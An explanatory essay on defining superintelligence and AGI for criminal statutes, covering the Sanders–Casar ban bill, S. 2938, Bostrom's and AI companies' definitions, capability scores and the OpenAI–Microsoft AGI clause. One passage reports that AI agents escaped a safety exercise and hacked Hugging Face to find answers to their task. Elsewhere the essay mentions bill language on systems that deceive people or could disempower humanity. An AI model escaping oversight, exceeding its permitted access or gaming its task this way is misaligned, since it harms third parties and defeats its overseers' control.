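# Defining Superintelligence and Artificial General Intelligence in Criminal Law

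## The terms and the legal background

Since 2025, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed laws on artificial superintelligence, which experts have not agreed how to recognise. At least one proposal would send people to prison for building it. A court could apply such a law only if it could tell superintelligent systems from merely very good ones, and that depends on how legislators define superintelligence.

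The main example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, or Sanders–Casar bill. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced it on 3 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released the same day, defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Anyone who developed or deployed such a system would face up to 20 years in prison.

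Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs about as well as people, or better, across a wide range of tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however strong, because it can only play chess.

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, usually means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) sets out the usual understanding that ASI is a stage beyond AGI.

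The summary's word "match" matters because it put systems that only equal people, which are ordinarily called AGI, under a ban named for something much stronger. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording arguably covered a product that the public could already use.

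The sponsors had not settled on one definition. In their press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human". A system that only matched a capable adult would meet the summary's definition but not the other two. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September dropped "match" and kept "exceed", so any claim about what the bill covers needs to include a date.

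### How a crime is built

The things that the prosecution has to prove to establish a criminal offence are called elements. One element is the prohibited act, such as possessing, selling or building something. In the Sanders–Casar summary, the acts are developing and deploying. Another element is the mental state, or mens rea, meaning what the accused intended, knew or consciously risked. Most offences also require proof of some fact about the world, such as that the goods were stolen or the powder was heroin. Where Congress has defined the thing in question, the prosecution has to show that this particular thing fits the definition.

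The standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and in *In re Winship* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that it applies to every fact necessary to the crime. Reasonable doubt about any one of those facts is therefore enough for an acquittal. Under a ban on developing superintelligence, one of them is that the system is superintelligent. If a prosecutor proves that a developer was greedy, careless and dishonest, but the jury has a reasonable doubt about whether the system was superintelligent, it should acquit the developer of this offence, though the developer may be guilty of others.

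US machine gun law shows how much can depend on a definition. Since 1986, federal law has barred private citizens from possessing newly made machine guns, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Congress defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", or that can readily be restored to do so. An ordinary semi-automatic rifle does not meet the definition because it fires one shot for each pull. A bump stock is an attachment that lets such a rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's still finger and the rifle fires nearly as fast as a machine gun.

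For about a decade the federal firearms bureau treated most bump stocks as legal. In 2018, after a gunman had used them in a mass shooting in Las Vegas, the bureau changed its reading of the law and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill, who owned a gun shop in Texas, surrendered two and sued. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the trigger resets between shots, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger. The dissenters focused on the shooter, who starts the whole burst with one pull. Keeping the same device went from lawful to criminal and back because the bureau, and then the Court, read a single phrase differently.

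Sanders and Casar's summary has its own counterpart to "readily restore": it also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach the human level. On evidence, though, the comparison with guns breaks down. Anyone can take a rifle apart, and nobody in Cargill's case seriously disputed how a bump stock works; the judges disagreed about what words meant. In a superintelligence trial the two sides could fight over the words and over the facts too, with rival experts testifying about what the system was able to do. (A definition can also be so unclear that a court strikes the law down, under the rule against vague criminal statutes.)

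### What the accused had in mind

Besides proving that the thing fits the definition, the prosecution must often prove that the defendant knew the facts that make it fit. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), Harold Staples was prosecuted for possessing a rifle that was not registered as a machine gun. Someone had filed down a metal part that stopped it from firing automatically and had fitted parts from a military rifle. Staples said that it had never fired automatically when he used it and that he did not know it could. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. It did not have to prove that he knew the statute, since ignorance of the law is seldom an excuse.

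Knowledge is one of several mental states that a legislature can require. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on, ranks four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. An executive is reckless if the company's engineers warn that the next training run will probably push a model over the legal threshold, the executive believes them but orders the run anyway for no good reason, and the model crosses the threshold. An executive who never thought about the risk, but should have, is negligent and has not committed an offence that requires recklessness, even if the resulting model is the same.

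Under strict liability, the prosecution must prove the act and the surrounding facts, but not what the accused knew or believed about them. For example, a driver who exceeds the limit because of a broken speedometer is still guilty of speeding. Legislatures mostly reserve strict liability for minor offences and for the regulation of things like food and drugs. US courts are reluctant to assume that Congress intended it where the punishment is heavy. In *Staples*, the Supreme Court gave the ten-year maximum sentence as one reason for requiring knowledge. The maximum under the Sanders–Casar bill is 20 years.

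A capability threshold is a legal line based on what a system can do. A gun owner can test a rifle at a range in a minute, but a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. By then, the developer has already done one of the prohibited acts, developing the model.

### Prison, fines and licences

Rules about AI can be enforced without prison, and the importance of the definition depends on the method. To impose a civil fine, the government usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. The fine can be very large, but it carries no prison sentence or criminal record. A doubtful definition causes fewer problems in a civil case, because a court that thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is "superintelligent" can still impose the fine, while a criminal jury should acquit on the same evidence.

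Under a licensing system, the argument takes place earlier, when a company applies for permission. A regulator examines the plan or the product, and the company may go ahead only if the regulator approves. Criminal law can still enforce the licensing requirement, as it does against people who practise medicine without a licence, but the prosecution's task is then much easier. It has to prove only that the defendant carried out the regulated activity without a licence, regardless of how competently.

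The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence outright and require a licence for "advanced" AI, a lower category. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, Roll Call reports, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the head of the department would decide what counts as advanced and could change the definition as the technology improved. That official could correct a bad definition within months, whereas the statute would define superintelligence and a jury would have to apply that definition. Sanders and Casar's summary applied the 20-year maximum to violations of both the pause and the ban, and likened it to the penalties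 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### From the first Senate bill to December 2026

Congress had a bill touching on superintelligence a year before Sanders and Casar announced theirs. On 29 September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as cosponsor. The bill, S. 2938, would direct the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the penalty is a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

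In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that some of their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. In the case Axios highlights, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers to their assigned task. Sanders and Casar cited these events in September as grounds for their bill. They also pointed out that each of the three companies had promised to stop or pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

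On 3 September the sponsors announced "forthcoming legislation" in a press release. The text followed on 23 September, and the bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described a permanent ban on any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, with up to 20 years in prison "in some cases". The bill also bans certain "precursor" traits, such as a capacity to deceive humans, that its sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence.

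Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules. He praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but withheld support for the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, raised partly by the industry, that the United States should not impose a pause on its own companies without an international agreement.

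The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats removed that obstacle in the November 2026 midterm elections by winning both chambers, with what Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, calls their largest majorities in decades. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has since called for a pause and a superintelligence ban on the first day of the new Congress. Wilkins doubts that this settles the matter, because more moderate Democrats have not said whether they will support the bill.

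President Trump is the larger obstacle. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost their majority, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that Trump might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. He may do so for narrower measures, such as the proposals for emergency shutdown mechanisms. He seems less likely to accept a ban that comes with a new cabinet department and an instruction to seek treaties, since he told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

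On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The declaration has no legal force, since only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that no vote followed and that the bill, as of early December, had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders conceded in the speech that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but added, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

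S. 5493 will almost certainly lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, because bills not passed by then expire. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets that month. The bill will then have a new number, and its sponsors can change the definition again.

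## How Bostrom and AI companies define the two terms

Anyone who redrafts the Sanders–Casar definition for the new Congress can draw on nearly thirty years of earlier definitions. Hardly any of these were written for use in court. Philosophers wanted a name for a possible future and companies wanted a mission statement, so they didn't need precise definitions. The main exception is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which for several years tied billions of dollars to the arrival of AGI.

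### Bostrom's superintelligence

The usual technical meaning of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A superintelligence could take any physical form, from a computer to cultured brain tissue, and need not be conscious.

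Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and he noted that one person outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom loosened his definition by replacing "the best human brains" with "humans". Under the new wording, a mind is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). He probably didn't intend to change the meaning, since a later chapter again compares superintelligence with the best current minds. In a statute, though, the shorter wording would invite a dispute, with the prosecutor arguing that "humans"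 means ordinary people and the defence arguing that it means the best ones.

The book describes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. By "much" Bostrom meant something like several orders of magnitude, or at least a hundredfold, and he trusted readers to interpret that sensibly. He estimated that a human mind running ten thousand times faster could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

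A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. This is a high bar because those systems include large organisations. Bostrom illustrated it by imagining a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion were a scientist of Einstein's rank, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

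A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly more intelligent, roughly as people are more intelligent than chimpanzees. More time or greater numbers would not close this gap, just as a thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years to think would not prove Pythagoras's theorem.

### OpenAI on AGI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces one early definition of AGI to a 1997 discussion of international security. The definition covered systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Like many later definitions, it required systems only to equal humans, not surpass them.

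OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to do more than match human performance. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A law that defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds humans might therefore well cover what OpenAI calls AGI.

"Most economically valuable work" is hard to apply because so much work is physical and the Charter gives no method of counting. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI without a body that outperformed everyone at all of those jobs would still fall short of "most", whether one counted jobs or wages. It might qualify if one counted individual tasks, since nurses and builders also do paperwork.

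A company could also sell a system that did all the work of an accounting department but required a person to approve each step, and then argue that the system was not AGI because it was not "highly autonomous".

OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In an April 2025 court filing in its dispute with co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) referred to artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Neither description mentions autonomy or economic work, or specifies how many things the system must do better than humans.

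### OpenAI on superintelligence

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leaders, defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". This definition depends on the meaning of AGI, which is also uncertain. They gave some idea of scale by saying it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international authority to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and wanted to exempt anything well below it from licences and audits, but they did not propose a number for the threshold.

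For the next few years, OpenAI often used the word "superintelligence" without explaining it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic but did not specify which systems counted as superintelligent. The company admitted that it did not know how to think about AI that could do tasks that would take a person centuries.

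OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them", according to The Decoder. This is a harder test than Bostrom's in one respect, because he compares AI with the smartest humans working unaided. However, OpenAI's definition only requires AI to outperform them narrowly, while Bostrom's requires a large margin.

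The difficulty is deciding which AI the humans may use. If they can use the system being tested, it outperforms them only when their involvement makes the result worse. Chess has roughly reached that point. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today the human partner adds little. If the humans may use only weaker AI, the threshold depends on how weak it is and rises whenever that AI improves, so a model could be superintelligent in March but not in October without having been altered.

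By November 2026 OpenAI was treating superintelligence as a range of capability, part of which it considered acceptable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. A criminal ban needs a point at which the crime begins, but Altman and Brockman did not say where even the first limit should be.

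They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a model to predict a huge body of text, and that the other techniques mostly make use of what this training produces. If so, perplexity should track a model's underlying ability, because it measures how well the model predicts text.

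Perplexity is simple to calculate. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

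This is attractive as a legal threshold because it is a number, but it provides no natural line between human and superhuman. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at the same task in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) and found them worse than even small models of the time, so by perplexity alone, AI overtook people years ago. The score also depends on the choice of text, and it leaves out much of what a developer can add after the initial training, such as practice at long chains of reasoning. Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do, which depends on people and their tools as much as on the model.

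### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. The scale starts with "emerging" systems, which equal an unskilled person or do somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th and "virtuoso" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

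The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English is compared with adults who are fluent and literate in English, so beating the median member of the public would not make it competent. The word "humans" alone does not specify the comparison group, and the choice makes a large difference. Most adults cannot program at all, so a very poor programmer is above the median for the whole population.

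Morris and colleagues applied the scale separately to narrow and general systems. They classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging AGI. They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and they reserved "artificial superintelligence" for general systems at the superhuman level. The expert and virtuoso levels lie between the two, so a legislator who wanted a ban to start above AGI but below artificial superintelligence could name either level.

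Two other choices in the paper would matter to anyone drafting an offence. Morris and colleagues classify a system by what it could do, even if no one has deployed it, because deployment depends on legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability. They also rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, so a virtuoso system keeps its performance level even if its owner uses it only as an adviser.

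The paper does not include a test, however. A competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, and somebody has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues thought a complete list was impossible and recommended a "living benchmark" that researchers could keep adding to. This is sensible for research, but in criminal law it would let researchers change what counts as a crime by adding tasks to the benchmark.

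### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it provides a way to test for this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with a large group of colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They based the test on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies many modern IQ tests. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, divided each into narrower ones, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people.

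Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The published scores, all from October 2025, were:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
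| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers can disguise such gaps. For example, a model that can process a very long document at once may seem to have long-term memory, but it retains nothing from one session to the next.

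Equal weights make the total easy to compute, but it can be misread. A system could score 90 while being unable to store any new long-term memories, a condition Hendrycks and colleagues compared to amnesia. It would not be AGI by their definition, even if it outperformed every living person at the other nine abilities. Such a rule would help a defendant, but it would seem odd to someone worried about dangerous AI, because a highly capable system without long-term memory can still do a lot of harm if it keeps good notes.

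The score also stops at the human level. A system that does arithmetic far better than an accountant gets the same 10 points as one that does it at the human level, so the test cannot distinguish AGI from superintelligence. The paper repeats Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence. It also separates AGI from economic impact by using another term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

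### The definitions compared

The table compares whom a system must outperform under each definition, by how much, and on what range of tasks, as well as whether it must be autonomous and whether it is tested on thinking or paid work.

| Definition | Comparator | Margin | Breadth | Autonomy | Cognition or work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998: superintelligence | Best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field | Not required | Cognition, including social skills |
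| Bostrom, 2014: superintelligence | "Humans" | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest | Not required | Cognition |
| OpenAI Charter: AGI | "Humans" | Any | Most economically valuable work | High | Economic work |
| OpenAI, 2023: superintelligence | AGI | Dramatically more capable | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, April 2026: superintelligence | Smartest humans with AI help | Any | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
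| Morris and colleagues: competent AGI | Median skilled adult | A tie is enough | Most cognitive tasks | Separate scale | Cognition |
| Morris and colleagues: superintelligence | Every human | Any | Wide range of cognitive tasks | Separate scale | Cognition |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | Well-educated adult | A tie is enough | All ten abilities | Not required | Cognition |

The definitions of superintelligence differ most on how far a system must outperform humans. Morris and colleagues would call a system superintelligent even if it were only slightly better than the best living specialist in every field, whereas Bostrom would require it to be much better. Under his wording, a jury would have to decide what counts as "much" better, and a developer could argue for a larger margin. Morris and colleagues set a clearer threshold, but a system could fall back below it if one unusually gifted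 person outperformed it.

Breadth causes more trouble in practice because AI can be far ahead of people at one task and behind a child at the next. "Practically every", "virtually all" and "most" allow different numbers of failures, and none of them comes with a list of fields. The proportion of fields in which an AI succeeds also depends on how finely they are divided. Counting "science" as one field and "social skills" as another gives a different proportion from counting forty sciences separately.

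Most definitions of superintelligence do not mention autonomy, although much of the fear of superintelligence concerns systems that act by themselves. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine that only answered questions could qualify if its answers were good enough. OpenAI's Charter, however, requires AGI to work autonomously. In theory, a system could therefore be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense without being AGI in OpenAI's.

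### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence complicate the idea that it is a stage beyond AGI, because a developer might get there from AGI without making the AI any cleverer.

Suppose a company trains a model that does every mental task as well as a competent professional, but none better. Under most of the definitions above, it is AGI. The company can copy it as easily as any other file. If it runs 10,000 copies, each working a hundred times faster than a person, it has the equivalent of a million professionals working around the clock. No copy produces an idea that a good professional could not have had, but together they might do as much work as one of the largest corporations, the scale OpenAI had in mind in 2023.

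By Bostrom's standards, this fleet is a borderline case of superintelligence. A hundredfold speed-up is at the low end of what he meant by "much faster". The fleet probably falls short as a collective superintelligence, which must outperform every existing thinking system by a wide margin, since UNESCO counted nearly nine million researchers worldwide in 2018. But the company could make the fleet faster with better chips and larger with more of them. At a billion copies, or ten thousand times human speed, it would be hard to deny that the fleet was superintelligent in Bostrom's 2014 sense.

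His 1998 paper supports the opposite conclusion, because it excludes groups. One of his reasons, that groups are bad at conversation, applies less to software copies. A company is bad at it because it has to hold meetings, but any one of the copies can talk to a customer while the others work. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, notes that when someone tries to take chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as quickly as the gum's owner would. The company did the clever work earlier, perhaps over months, by arranging for that employee to be there. Software copies could do that work much faster. Bostrom's other reason, that a group is not an intellect, is harder to settle, and in his book he allowed that a collective might become a single mind if its parts were closely enough connected.

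There are good reasons to doubt that numbers and speed are as powerful as the arithmetic suggests. Many problems do not divide into parts that people, or copies, can work on separately. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking each other's work are less useful than a thousand different experts. Many real-world processes are also slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years, however fast the researchers think.

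Amodei avoids the term AGI and instead defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which its owner can run as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Altman has also used a measure of total capacity. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, he told a summit in India in 2026 that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. That could happen even if no single system were more intelligent than a clever person.

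A court would therefore have to decide what counts as "the system". If it means the model, a company could run a billion copies without crossing the legal threshold. If it means everything running together, the developer may have trained a lawful model that becomes unlawful when a customer rents enough computers. The tests of Morris and Hendrycks do not help much, because they measure what a system can do on a given task. Hendrycks and colleagues do include speed, but only up to the human level.

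### AGI as a term in a contract

The scope of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in the company in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal would exclude AGI itself. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Musk and Altman, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI, which is the Charter's definition changed from plural to singular.

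A phrase from OpenAI's mission statement thus limited Microsoft's rights. OpenAI said on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI. OpenAI could therefore reduce the value of Microsoft's large investment by announcing that it had done so, and the definition was loose enough that the announcement could be disputed for years.

In 2023 the two companies signed a further agreement with a financial test for AGI. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the Charter's test, so a system would have to outperform people and also meet the financial test.

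Profit is easier to count than intelligence, but it measures something else. A highly intelligent system would fail the test if its owner gave it away, while a popular one might do well without being especially intelligent. The test also referred to what systems were *able* to earn, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits. The practical benefit for Microsoft was delay, since OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

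The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, along with its exclusive right to offer developers access to the models through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what definition its members would apply.

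The negotiators also made less of the agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached, relying partly on dates and amounts of computing power, which are much easier to check than intelligence. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and now covered models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, a limit on computing power would apply.

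The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that OpenAI chief executive Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had been dismissive of companies that declare their own AGI milestones. Altman and Pachocki preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

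On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed, nor had the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. They amended the agreement again in April. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both inferred that the AGI clause is no longer in force, which seems right because the public terms now depend on dates and sums of money. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a further revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity he describes was already part of the April terms.

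Unlike a developer facing prison, OpenAI and Microsoft could abandon their definition of AGI, because both could bargain and both had something to gain from certainty. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* reports, OpenAI owed Microsoft the same share of its revenue whether or not he was right.

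## How two US Senate bills define superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal defined superintelligence in their bill a year before Sanders and Casar published a definition, and the two definitions share some wording. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it a crime to build a superintelligent system, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not fine or imprison anyone for building one.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

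According to Legisletter, S. 2938 sets three conditions for artificial superintelligence, and a system must meet all of them because they are joined by "and". The AI must be able to work on its own for long periods in open-ended environments. It must "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains. It must also "potentially" be able to change itself in ways that defeat human control.

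The autonomy condition excludes many systems, including any that answers every question brilliantly but only when asked, because it does not operate by itself. It also excludes a chess program that could play unattended for a year, because a chessboard is not an open-ended environment. Bostrom's definitions have no autonomy condition.

The word "potentially" makes the self-modification condition harder to interpret. It could mean that the system must already be able to rewrite itself and escape control, even if it never does, in which case few systems would qualify. Or it could mean that the system might one day gain that ability, which is hard to rule out for any advanced model.

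The performance condition includes the word "match", so a system that only equals people can satisfy it. The bill's opening section refers to AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", which is a broader standard than the "most" in its definition of superintelligence. A system could therefore be broad enough for the bill's definition of superintelligence but not for its description of human-level AI.

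This loose wording does little harm, because no penalty depends on whether a model is superintelligent. The duties in the U.S. Senate text fall on developers of "advanced" systems, which are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must take part in the Department of Energy's testing programme and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. They may not release an advanced system unless they comply. A developer who breaks these rules faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum fine and provides for no prison sentence.

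The term appears instead in the instructions to the Secretary of Energy, who would help Congress work out whether AI under human control could reach superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the Secretary would also draw up options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. A definition with a low threshold would mean drawing up those options sooner. But an unclear definition is less of a problem here than in a criminal trial, because an official can explain in a report that the answer depends on the definition, while a jury has to choose between guilty and not guilty.

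### The summary of 3 September

The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September contains two tests. The performance test covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The danger test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

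The overlap in wording suggests that the summary draws on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. If so, it removes the autonomy and self-modification conditions and replaces "most domains" with "a broad range", which lowers the threshold. It also attaches a maximum of 20 years in prison to a term that previously triggered no penalty.

The tests are joined by "or", so prosecutors could choose whichever was easier to prove, or argue both. If they argued both, the jury might split, with seven jurors believing that the system matches human performance but could not disempower anyone, and five believing the reverse. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court explained that federal jurors must agree on every element of a crime, but not always on the means by which the defendant satisfied it. They can convict a defendant of robbery by threat even if some of them think he used a knife and others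 think he used a gun. A prosecutor would argue that the two tests are different ways of proving one element, that the system is superintelligent. The defence would reply that matching human performance and being able to disempower humanity are too different to be treated as one element.

The phrase "a broad range" favours the prosecution because it does not specify what proportion of subjects a system must handle well. A prosecutor could show that a model matches people at forty varied subjects, from tax law to organic chemistry. Even if the defence showed that it does badly at sixty others, forty might still be a broad range. The word "cognitive" limits the test to mental abilities, so it would not help the developer to show that the system cannot do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

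The phrase "can easily be modified" extends the definition to systems that have not reached the human level. A model might do poorly at some tasks only because its developer has blocked it from searching the web or running code, and removing the block could take a minute. Further training might take a well-funded laboratory a weekend but would be impossible for most customers. The summary does not specify whether cost matters or who must find the modification easy, and many modifications are easy for a company with thousands of engineers and huge computing resources.

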